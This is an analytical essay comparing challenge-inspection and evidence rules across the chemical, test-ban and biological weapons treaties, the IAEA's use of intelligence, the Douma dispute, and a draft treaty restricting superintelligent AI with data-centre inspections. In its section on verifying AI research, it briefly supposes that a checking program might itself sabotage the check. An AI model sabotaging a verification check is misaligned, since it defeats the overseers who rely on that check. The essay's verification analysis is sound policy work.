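The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI. Any of them can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory, declared or not. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the procedure. The accuser sends its request to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and to its Executive Council. The council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the vote. Stopping an inspection therefore takes the votes of 31 of the council's 41 members, and the inspection goes ahead if 11 members don't vote.

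The test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force, requires votes to approve an inspection rather than to block one. At least 30 of its council's 51 members would have to vote in favor within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members could prevent an inspection by abstaining. Negotiators had planned on a simple majority but raised the threshold in August 1996 to satisfy China.

Abstentions therefore help the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused party under the test-ban treaty. When the IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, 17 of its 35 members, or 49%, voted in favour. The finding against Iran in 2025 received 19 votes, or 54%. Neither share would have been enough to send inspectors under the test-ban treaty, which requires 59% of the council. Both inspections would have gone ahead under the chemical weapons treaty, because only six members opposed the first finding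 and three the second. A vote to inspect a site might attract more support than a vote to find a violation, but a government that wants to offend neither side may abstain on both.

The difference between the treaties is partly reasonable, because test-ban inspections can be much larger and longer, which gives a state more reason to want a vote before it admits foreign scientists. A chemical inspection covers one site and lasts at most 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to more. A test-ban inspection can cover 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 days.

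### Five days' notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists what a request must contain. The accusing state must name the country, the point of entry, and the size and type of site, say which rule it thinks the other state is breaking, and supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. The annex sets no standard of proof and does not require corroboration, so one agent's account could be enough. The test-ban treaty is stricter about the kind of evidence. A request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring network, technical information from national technical means, or both, so a defector's account would not be enough by itself.

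Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention disagree about whether a state must consult the country it suspects before demanding an inspection. Article IX says members should "whenever possible" seek clarification from each other, and a state that receives such a request has ten days to answer. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that China, Iran and Russia have read this as a duty to exhaust all consultations first. The European Union replies that the same sentence preserves the right to an inspection, and that negotiators deliberately weakened "shall" to "should". The EU's reading fits the text much better. The other reading would also give a guilty state at least ten days to remove evidence.

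Even without consultations, the accused state gets advance notice of an inspection. Suppose the inspectors land at noon on Monday. The state must be told their destination by midnight on Sunday. It has until noon on Tuesday to accept the accuser's boundary around the site or propose a wider one, and until midnight that day to take the team to the boundary. The two sides can then argue about the boundary for another 72 hours. The state must let the inspectors in by midnight on Friday, 108 hours after the landing and five days after the notice.

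The annex's rules are meant to seal the site in the meantime. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the state has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they watch the exits themselves, search departing lorries and take samples of air and soil from a strip outside the fence. These rules are well suited to a convoy like the one that left an Iraqi camp by the back in 1991, carrying magnets too large to fit in a car. But inspectors may not search people or private cars on their way out, so someone could remove a laboratory notebook or a drive holding a copy of an AI model.

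### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

Under managed access, the inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose, or in exceptional cases admit one inspector instead of the team. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover.

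A drug company, for example, may fear that a soil or wipe sample will reveal its newest product. The state can insist that the laboratory disclose only whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The inspectors then learn whether the plant has handled the nerve agent sarin, but nothing about the drug.

This compromise fails if the alleged weapon is not on the lists. In July 2025 Israel's deputy ambassador to the Netherlands said that Iran had spent two decades making weapons from pharmaceutical agents, mainly anaesthetics, according to FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026). FDD is an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Common anaesthetics are not on the treaty's lists, so an inspection limited to listed chemicals could find nothing even if the allegation were true. Inspectors would have to look for things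 a hospital supplier does not need, such as equipment for filling grenades. Israel cannot demand an inspection because it signed the convention but never ratified it. FDD suggests that Israel consider joining, and that Israel and the United States may eventually need to bomb Iran's chemical weapons sites.

Formally, no member may refuse a challenge inspection. The annex lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches and its national security, but not to hide a violation. A 1998 US law goes further and lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security. If a president used that power, other states could hardly expect Syria or Iran to accept inspections.

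Both treaties also allow penalties for malicious accusers. After a chemical inspection, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. The test-ban treaty allows harsher penalties for a frivolous or abusive request. Its council can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the council. Neither treaty punishes an honest mistake. If every false alarm risked a penalty, states would report only what they were already sure of, when they had little need of inspectors.

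### Why no state has demanded one

The chemical convention took effect in April 1997, and in more than 29 years no member has demanded a challenge inspection, though members have made plenty of accusations. On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a building in Douma, near Damascus, and the chlorine killed about 43 people, according to Greengarden. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites. They aimed 76 at the Barzah research centre, where OPCW inspectors had found no listed chemicals on either of their last two visits.

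Greengarden, then a law student, argues that the allies should have demanded an inspection. If they knew the buildings well enough to target them, they could have drawn the boundary of the site to be inspected. At least 12 council members had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and backed the strikes, one more than an accuser needs. The earlier visits to Barzah were weak evidence of innocence. Syria learned of the first on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds, and let the team in on 25 February. The inspectors did not see every area. In samples from a November 2018 visit, they later found traces of a listed chemical, which Syria never adequately explained.

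One of several competing explanations for why governments hold back is that a request would expose intelligence. In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran had thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, but it never asked for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American chemical weapons specialist, suspected that the US government did not want to reveal how it knew. Greengarden thinks this worry is weaker for Syria, because victims posted thousands of videos of attacks. But a video of an attack does not show where the attacker stores the gas, so the accuser would usually still need intelligence to name a site.

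A second explanation is fear of retaliation, since Syria could have demanded to see an American laboratory. Greengarden expects that the council would vote down such a request as frivolous. This seems too hopeful, because the same rule would have protected Syria's request, and Syria too would have needed only 11 council members to do nothing.

A government may also worry that inspectors will find nothing and that the accused party will call this proof of innocence. If a state is 60% sure that a secret store exists, and inspectors arriving after five days' notice would find such a store 30% of the time, a clean inspection should lower its confidence only to about 51%. Most foreign ministers would find that hard to explain in public. Greengarden points out that the treaty sets no limit on repeat requests, but an accuser whose first inspection found nothing will find a second harder to justify.

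Finally, governments have had easier options than demanding a challenge inspection. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in Syria, which did not depend on a challenge. In 2025 the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons, and it imposed sanctions without demanding an inspection. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), Britain said that Sudan should investigate the allegations itself and share the results. After Ukraine published its own report on Russia's use of riot-control agents in battle, Britain asked the OPCW to identify those responsible.

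The fear of exposing sources fits Iran in 2000 best. For Syria, the easier choices and the risk of an empty result probably explain more, since the allies had already decided to strike and an inspection that found nothing at Barzah would have embarrassed them. Tucker warned that the longer no state makes a request, the more dramatic the first one will seem, and the more evidence others will expect from the state that makes it.

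### Whether an unused power deters

The power to demand an inspection can work without being used if it deters potential violators. Deterred violations leave no record, so only the failures are visible, and Syria is a clear one. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, every other member gained the right to demand an inspection of any building in the country, but Syria kept using chlorine as a weapon. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites besides the 26 that Syria had declared might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. By then OPCW teams had visited 23 sites with the new government's help and thought that at least two locations should perhaps have been declared.

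A rough estimate suggests why the threat was weak. After 29 years without a request, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 31, or about 3%. If an inspection would find a hidden store half the time, a violator would face less than a 2% chance of exposure each year. The risk should be somewhat higher for a notorious suspect, but even Syria, one of the most notorious, never faced a request. The power to demand an inspection may still discourage a government that has little to gain from cheating. It also obliges officials everywhere to prepare for inspectors, and several states have held practice inspections.

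### Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that believes another is breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, with "all possible evidence". The council may order an investigation if nine of its 15 members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it. No member used this procedure until 2022.

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention discussed the charge in Geneva in September and reached no agreement. On 24 October Russia sent the Security Council a complaint with some 300 pages of documents and a draft resolution. The resolution would have created a commission of all 15 council members to investigate.

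Some of the documents Russia cited were probably genuine, but they were weak evidence of whether Ukraine had a weapons programme or a health programme. They included a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry and lists of dangerous microbes in Ukrainian collections. The Pentagon acknowledged spending about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites, to secure microbes left from Soviet times and to detect outbreaks. A country with that kind of health programme would have the same agreement and lists, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Russia also cited orders to destroy samples when the invasion began, but the WHO had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples in case shelling released them.

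Two items suggested weapons more directly: a letter in which a Ukrainian company asked a Turkish drone maker whether its aircraft could carry a 20-litre sprayer, and an American patent for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes. The letter did not mention microbes, and a device can be patented without being built.

UN disarmament officials told the council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution fell seven votes short of the nine it needed, so the three votes against it did not count as vetoes.

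The filter stopped a poorly supported complaint without testing the evidence. Under the chemical rule, a vote of two for, three against and ten abstentions would have sent inspectors, because blocking an inspection would have taken 12 objections on a council of 15. An independent visit might have been useful, since Russia kept repeating the charge and could say that its opponents had blocked an inquiry. But the commission Russia proposed was not independent, because it would have included both Russia and the United States. Chemical inspection teams may not include nationals of the accuser or the accused.

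The same filter would also stop a well-supported complaint against any of the five permanent members. Russia, for example, could veto an investigation of its own laboratories however strong the evidence.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for inspecting AI sites gives a similar privilege to two countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. No government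 has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. This body would have no spies or satellites. Article X makes the members' intelligence a main source of information. It also forbids members from interfering with each other's national technical means or deliberately hiding things from them.

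Insiders are the other main source. Article X protects employees, suppliers, officials and researchers who report violations in good faith, and their families. Members may not punish them, secrecy clauses in their contracts become void, and other countries must offer them asylum. A Chinese engineer who knows of a secret data centre could report it and leave the country with her family.

This protection has a serious gap. The technical body must keep the engineer's identity secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. But another paragraph of the same article requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without "filter[ing] or withhold[ing]" any. Read literally, this requirement would send her report to the government she is accusing. Article X has no rule for which paragraph takes priority. Until someone fixes the text, she would be safer reporting to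 a foreign government, which Article X also allows.

Any member could then request a challenge inspection on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The council could ask for more information, drop the matter, or approve the inspection by consensus. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. These searches could find a drive in someone's pocket, which the chemical rules would miss, but they can't stop someone from deleting files or sending them over a network. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who are chosen from lists prepared beforehand. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

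| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests (not in force) | Biological weapons | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 object | 30 of 51 must agree | 9 of 15 in the Security Council, with no veto | The United States and China must both agree |
| Evidence | "All appropriate information" | Network data or technical intelligence | "All possible evidence" | "Credible information" |
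| Speed | Access within 5 days of notice | Team arrives within 6 days of request | No deadline | Access within 24 hours of approval |
| Penalty for abuse | Possible share of costs | Costs, loss of right to request, loss of council seat | None | None specified for requests |

Scher and colleagues write that they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their draft keeps the convention's short notice but reverses its voting rule. The convention gives the accused party no vote on its own inspection, while the draft lets the United States and China each veto any inspection, including inspections of their own sites.

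### One state may strike, but two must agree to look

Article XII allows a single member to use force if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards. Since its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself there too.

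The draft therefore requires more agreement to inspect a building than to destroy it. The two standards of evidence, "credible information" and "credible evidence", are almost the same, and the draft defines neither.

Its drafters argue that no treaty on AI can work without both the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect the two governments to rely on their own intelligence whatever the treaty says. They also argue that no agreement can stop a state from using force when it thinks its security requires it. Writing the right to use force into the treaty, they say, makes the threat clearer and allows the treaty to set limits. They chose short deadlines so that members might wait for a ruling before they act. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a formal concern and five days to explain itself, half the time that the chemical convention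 allows. The drafters made these choices because they believe a mistake would be irreversible. If a hidden project could end human life within weeks, a state that waited for a committee might act too late.

That belief supports an emergency exception but not the veto on inspections, which makes states more likely both to attack innocent sites and to leave real projects running. The outside report described at the beginning left a 17% chance that the allegation was true, so a state that bombs on such a report will hit an innocent site about five times out of six. If an inspection would find a real project 80% of the time, finding one would make the case for stopping it far stronger, and finding nothing would lower the probability to about 4%. A veto keeps this information from everyone, and states with more to hide have more reason to use it.

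The veto also makes a refusal harder to act on. Barring chemical inspectors breaks the treaty, so other members can act on the refusal itself. A veto in the AI council would be legal, and an innocent government might use it routinely to protect military or commercial secrets. If 95% of guilty governments and 60% of innocent ones would veto an inspection, a veto would raise the probability of guilt only from 17% to about 24%.

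The one good defence of the veto is that nobody can force inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre, so a rule requiring access might only lead to an open breach and the collapse of the treaty. But Article XII has a similar practical limit, since both countries have nuclear weapons and neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres. In practice, the threat of force would apply to other states, and so would the inspections, because those states have no veto.

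The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year already protects a country from harassment, so the veto is not needed for that purpose. A better rule would give each of the two powers a fixed number of inspections to use against the other without a vote, and a frivolous request would waste one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such quotas in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which at first allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year. Those inspections covered only listed missile sites, however, and a visit to an undeclared AI laboratory could reveal much more.

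Article XII should also mention inspections. It lists trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as steps to try before force, but not a request to see the site. The list is open-ended, so a careful government could still ask for access first. The bombings of the Syrian reactor in 2007 and of Barzah in 2018 suggest that governments under pressure may not wait for an inspection.

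### Spies, insiders and search warrants

The idea of using outside reports as a basis for AI inspections predates this draft. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguished what states can detect from a distance from what they can check only with the suspected state's approval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, with no new technology, if governments let them in. It is harder to know which undeclared building to visit.

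*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up to the draft treaty, ranks 28 ways of checking for banned research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. Intelligence gathering comes next, but it would have less to find than it did with weapons programmes. About half of the improvements behind two leading models needed fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

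To encourage insiders to report, Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would bring in more reports, both true and false. The commission limits the false ones by paying only after a successful case, and an AI scheme should do the same. The earlier draft also warned that governments might see rewards from abroad as paying their citizens to betray them.

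If enough insiders could report a secret project, their silence is some evidence that there isn't one. If 200 people know about a project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. Scher expects AI to do a large share of AI research by the time any such treaty takes effect, so a system that relies on people to report may weaken just when it is needed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would also have protected employees vouch for what their employer says. Scher would have at least five people from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way. If the signers all fear the same boss, their signatures are not independent evidence, so protecting them matters more than how many sign.

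Scher proposes an alternative to the council's veto over entry to a suspected site. An international judge could approve a search warrant for buildings, files and computers. The host country would consent to the judge's appointment once, in advance, and would not vote on each search. The chemical convention has a similar process but uses a 12-hour vote instead of a judge. Scher's proposal would work only if the judge could see enough of the intelligence to assess it, and the agencies that own the intelligence might refuse to share it.

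Inspectors would then need a form of managed access designed for computers. The chemical rules let the host log off its machines, which in an AI laboratory would hide what the inspectors came to see. Scher describes a program that reads a company's code and reports only whether it contains banned research, as the limited chemical analysis reports only listed substances. He warns that someone might trick the program or that it might itself sabotage the check. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes running such checks in a data centre that both sides have verified, without exposing the underlying data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to cryptographic methods that can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's internal values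 or data. Such a proof can support a claim about a computer that both sides know about, but it cannot show that no other computer exists.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun working on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the two countries could turn shared goals into specific claims that each could check. It groups verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that practical arrangements still need research and testing. This starting point is more modest than a right to search any building, and probably more realistic. The two governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could disrupt even those talks.

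## Why accused parties reject findings based on secret evidence

An accused party may reject inspectors' findings even after they have visited a site. Iran told the IAEA in 2020 that "fabricated information" from intelligence services gave the agency no right to ask for visits. Syria's government alleged that Western intelligence services had prepared the OPCW's reports on Syrian chemical weapons in advance, according to Good Authority's *Holding Syria accountable for chemical attacks will be tough without sharing intelligence* (2020).

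A guilty government will raise such objections whatever the evidence, and an innocent one might too, so a rejection is hardly evidence of guilt or innocence. The objections matter more for their effect on other governments, most of which gather little intelligence themselves but still have to vote. Eleven members of the IAEA's board abstained in the 2011 vote on Syria and eleven in the 2025 vote on Iran.

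### Five objections

An accused party cannot answer evidence it cannot see. If a secret document describes an explosives test at a certain base in March 2003, an innocent government could produce the base's records for that month, but only if somebody tells it the place and date. Tariq Rauf, a former head of the IAEA's office for verification and security policy, told Gevorgyan for *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026) that governments often provide intelligence on condition that the agency does not show it to the accused state.

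But disclosing secret evidence can help the accused party destroy other evidence. According to *Secrets in Global Governance*, a 2020 book by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, Germany released drone photographs during the wars in Yugoslavia, which alerted Serbian leaders and let them remove evidence from mass graves. A governance body can also base its finding on evidence the accused party can examine, such as uranium particles from that party's soil. The objection to secret evidence is therefore strongest when the other evidence would not be enough to support the finding.

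Accused parties also point out that their accusers are often their enemies. Israel and the United States supplied much of the material about Iran's weapons work, and both have since bombed the country. But enemies have the most reason to look, and inspectors can test their claims, as the IAEA did at the Turquzabad warehouse. Intelligence can also help the accused. Hibbs (2014) recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that in 2002 Russia gave the agency information that cast doubt on American claims that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

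Accused parties also complain that only a few states have much intelligence to share, so those states decide who comes under suspicion. Suppose a government with good spies has 20 rivals and 20 friends, two countries in each group are cheating, and it detects one cheat in each group. It reports the rival and keeps quiet about the friend. The oversight body has then received one true report, but could wrongly infer from it that only the rivals cheat. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to behave this way, because exposing an ally usually harms the government that does it.

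This selectiveness means that the absence of reports about a country with powerful friends is weak evidence of its innocence, so the body needs to do its own searches in those countries as well. The selectiveness does not excuse the rival, which did cheat. PIR Center (2022), a Russian institute, summarises a study by Savva Nikulin that accuses the IAEA of treating Iran harshly while accepting dubious explanations from Egypt, South Korea and Japan. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium in 2000, and in 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. The amount was tiny and South Korea cooperated quickly, which justifies much of the difference in treatment. It is harder to answer Nikulin's further point that the agency has no clear procedure for deciding when a breach becomes non-compliance, so nobody can easily show that it treated two countries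 by the same rule.

The fourth objection concerns consent. States accept particular checks when they join a treaty, and many would have refused if they had expected foreign intelligence services to help choose the targets. The IAEA can reply that its statute already invites members to pass on information, and that using this information gives inspectors no new right of entry. The OPCW had a harder case to make in 2018, when its members voted to let it name the users of chemical weapons.

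Finally, a government that wants to attack may use the finding as cover. An allegation against Iran seems more impartial coming from the IAEA than from Israel, Iran's enemy. But governments have attacked without such a finding. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after the agency had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before the agency knew about it. An agency that weakened its findings for fear of a war would also deprive governments of the information they need to argue against one.

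### The quarrel over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

Governments began arguing about the IAEA's use of intelligence soon after the discoveries in Iraq. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), written by two Russian diplomats posted to Vienna, describes a board meeting in December 1991. Hans Blix, then director general, said that an agency relying only on Iraqi officials would have been a "paper tiger". He proposed that two specialists, reporting directly to him, should examine outside information and advise him whether to use it. The agency could then ask the state concerned for an explanation, and he thought this would protect the state's sovereignty.

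Western governments supported Blix, but many developing countries feared that the agency would give respectability to foreign spies. In February 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could obtain additional information, but did not take up Blix's proposal to call on all members to supply what they knew about violations. It also did not settle how the agency should handle the information it received.

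The practice became routine without agreed rules. The argument resumed in 2012, when the agency was extending its state-level concept, under which it plans inspections around a country as a whole. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the board that Western countries wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" so they could enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

His complaint became more plausible that autumn, when the Associated Press published what it described as an Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. It said officials from a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked the document to strengthen the case for stopping the programme. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen and assessed the document, and that outsiders knew too little about it for it to add to the case against Iran. The leak was therefore poor evidence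 about Iran, but it strongly suggested that governments would use such material for their own purposes.

The IAEA's members asked its director general, Yukiya Amano, to explain the concept. His answer, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), provoked what Laura Rockwood, a former lawyer at the agency, calls a "decidedly vitriolic response". Rockwood complains that some states used the occasion to reopen debate over measures that had been in place since the early 1990s.

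After a year of consultations, Amano issued a longer account in August 2014. Maslov and Ustinov acknowledge that it described the agency's procedures for third-party information for the first time. Amano called this information a small but sometimes important part of what the agency uses, and said that staff review it critically and compare it with other evidence. He set no firm limits on its use. A committee record from that September shows that governments were still debating what should be the "primary basis for drawing conclusions" (IAEA, 2014).

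Russia wanted a stricter rule. Under it, the agency would consider third-party information when planning inspections, and especially when drawing conclusions, only if its staff were ready to defend that information in an open discussion with member states. Western governments called this micromanagement. In 2018 Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, said Russia was trying to undermine the agency's ability to evaluate all the information available to it.

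The Russian rule seems right for conclusions but wrong for planning inspections. A finding of non-compliance can lead to sanctions, so a government that votes on one should be able to question the evidence. But an inspector who has to defend a tip in public before visiting a warehouse warns its owner and may expose the person who sent the tip. An unexplained visit also damages a country's reputation, as Russia's supporters could fairly reply, but the damage is smaller than that from a finding, and the visit itself can repair it.

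Maslov and Ustinov overstate how much the agency has depended on intelligence. They write that intelligence was the basis for almost all the board's reports of non-compliance up to 2011, which covered Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The claim fits Syria best, but Romania asked to be inspected, Libya had already admitted its programme, and the finding against North Korea was based on the agency's own samples.

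### Reports that came before the bombs

The IAEA's critics made a much graver charge after the attacks on Iran. The agency circulated a critical report on 31 May 2025, its board adopted a resolution on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. Esmail Baghaei, the spokesman of Iran's foreign ministry, said that Western governments had used a biased report to write the resolution and that Israel had then used the resolution as its final pretext. During the bombing, Rafael Grossi, its director general, said that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Baghaei replied that Grossi had said this too late.

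Rauf takes a position between Iran and the agency's defenders. He thinks that reliance on intelligence has helped politicise the state-level approach. He thinks intelligence can justify asking a question, but that the agency needs further evidence before it does more than ask. He adds that the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget, and that many people saw Amano as close to Washington. But he calls it "not at all accurate" to infer from the sequence of events that the agency's reports were the basis for the attacks.

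The dates support him on that point. Israel could not have planned such a large operation in the day after the board's vote, and probably not in the two weeks after the report. For 2026, Rauf dates the agency's report to 28 February and the attack to about 2 March. But the second war began on 28 February, too soon for anyone to have organised the air campaign after reading the report.

Baghaei's charge could hold even if the finding did not cause the attack, though, because a government can plan a war first and use a finding to justify it afterwards. The agency can do little about that. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the 2025 attack, he said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs. That was close to what anyone could calculate from the agency's published figures, which came from routine monitoring of declared material and not from intelligence. He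 could therefore have cited his best-known number even if the agency had been banned from using secret evidence.

The agency has more control over how people read its conclusions. It did state in its May 2025 report that there were no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme, but that statement was in a long document mainly about older activities. Putting it beside the main finding would not have stopped the attack, but it would have made the finding harder to misuse and left Grossi with less to clarify after the bombing began.

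Rauf also says that Western governments emphasize Iran's failures to cooperate, while Russia and China emphasize its cooperation. He credits Grossi with restoring the agency's reputation for technical independence, but Iran's government accuses Grossi of bias.

### Chlorine at Douma

The dispute over Syria was mainly about samples, witnesses and what an international body keeps confidential, and less about intelligence. The OPCW's fact-finding mission there had to determine whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but it had no authority to say who. The mission reported a use when it had "reasonable grounds" for that conclusion, a standard that many international inquiries share. The standard roughly requires reliable and consistent information that would lead a careful person to believe the claim, which is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges at the International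 Criminal Court can issue an arrest warrant if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime, but they need much stronger evidence to convict.

Russia mainly challenged the samples' chain of custody. After sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the mission considered the town too dangerous to visit. Rescue workers gave it samples, but it could not verify where the samples had been before then. This was a real weakness, but mission members watched doctors in Turkey take samples from three of the dead, and those showed exposure to sarin or a similar agent. Syria's own government also handed over samples from the town that contained sarin, which a forger working for the rebels could hardly have planted.

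Inspectors did reach the scene at Douma, but only two weeks after the attack of 7 April 2018. They found one yellow gas cylinder on a roof terrace, above the rooms where many of the victims had died, and another on a bed in a different building. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It found no nerve agents. Outside engineers it consulted thought the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from the air.

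Two months later, an internal document appeared online in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had examined the cylinders, concluded that both had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. Only the government and its allies flew aircraft over Douma, so dropped cylinders would implicate the government, while hand-placed ones suggested that rebels had staged the scene. Later leaks showed that a second inspector had complained in 2018 that an edited draft exaggerated the evidence for chlorine and left out how low the measured concentrations were. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists had also doubted whether chlorine explained the victims' symptoms.

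The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson's assessment concerned who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate. In February 2020 investigators hired by the organisation found that Henderson and the second inspector had breached confidentiality. Arias added that Henderson had not been a member of the mission, and that the second inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the later analysis. Henderson disputed this account of his role.

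Arias's reply about the mandate was weak, because the mission had discussed how the cylinders came to rest and so could have discussed a colleague's different answer. His point about timing was much better, since an inspector who left in August could not judge tests and expert studies from the following months. But readers of the March 2019 report could not weigh any of this, because nobody had told them about the disagreement. When they learned of it from a leak, the secrecy made the dissent look stronger than it was.

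The OPCW has good reasons for confidentiality in most of its work, since it inspects chemical companies and military sites. It has also accommodated odd requests. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* recalls that South Korea refused to be named among the countries that had destroyed their chemical weapons, so the OPCW referred to it as "another State Party". But the OPCW can protect a factory's formula or a witness's name without hiding a disagreement about the angle at which a cylinder fell.

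### The power to name the attacker

From 2015 to 2017, a joint body of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun and others, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia vetoed the body's renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. Britain then proposed that the OPCW take over the task, and OPCW members agreed by 82 votes to 24 on 27 June 2018.

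That was 77% of the votes cast, above the two thirds required, but only about 42% of all the members. Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW no power to assign blame, and that adding one required amending the treaty. Supporters replied that the convention requires the members' conference to oversee compliance, and that the OPCW could oversee very little if it could confirm an attack but not investigate who was responsible. Both readings are arguable. Deciding by vote was lawful under the conference's rules, but it let Russia and Syria reject every later finding without discussing the evidence.

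Russia was defending its ally Syria as well as an interpretation of the treaty. Al-Bab (2019) puts Russia's exports to Syria in 2010 at $1.1 billion and its investments there at $19.4 billion. It also warns that if governments can frustrate investigations in Syria for political reasons, they can do so elsewhere.

The new investigation team reported on Douma on 27 January 2023. It had statements from 66 witnesses and data from 70 samples, and had modelled how the cylinders fell and the gas spread. It also examined whether somebody had staged the attack and asked governments for evidence of this. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The report addressed Henderson's hypothesis much more fully than the 2019 one, but it came nearly four years after his document leaked, and Syria and Russia rejected it.

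Since Assad's fall in December 2024, OPCW teams have been able to visit places his government kept closed. Their findings so far support the old suspicion that the government's declaration was incomplete, but do not show who dropped the cylinders at Douma.

Witnesses there can also speak more freely. Three medical workers from a Douma hospital told the news agency Agence France-Presse that Syrian security officials had pressed them to deny the attack while the inspectors were in the country. Russia had used denials from hospital staff as evidence that the attack was staged, but the denials these three gave under Assad have now lost nearly all their value. Their new statements also deserve some caution, because they now live under a government that benefits from blaming Assad.

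### Whether protecting intelligence brings more of it

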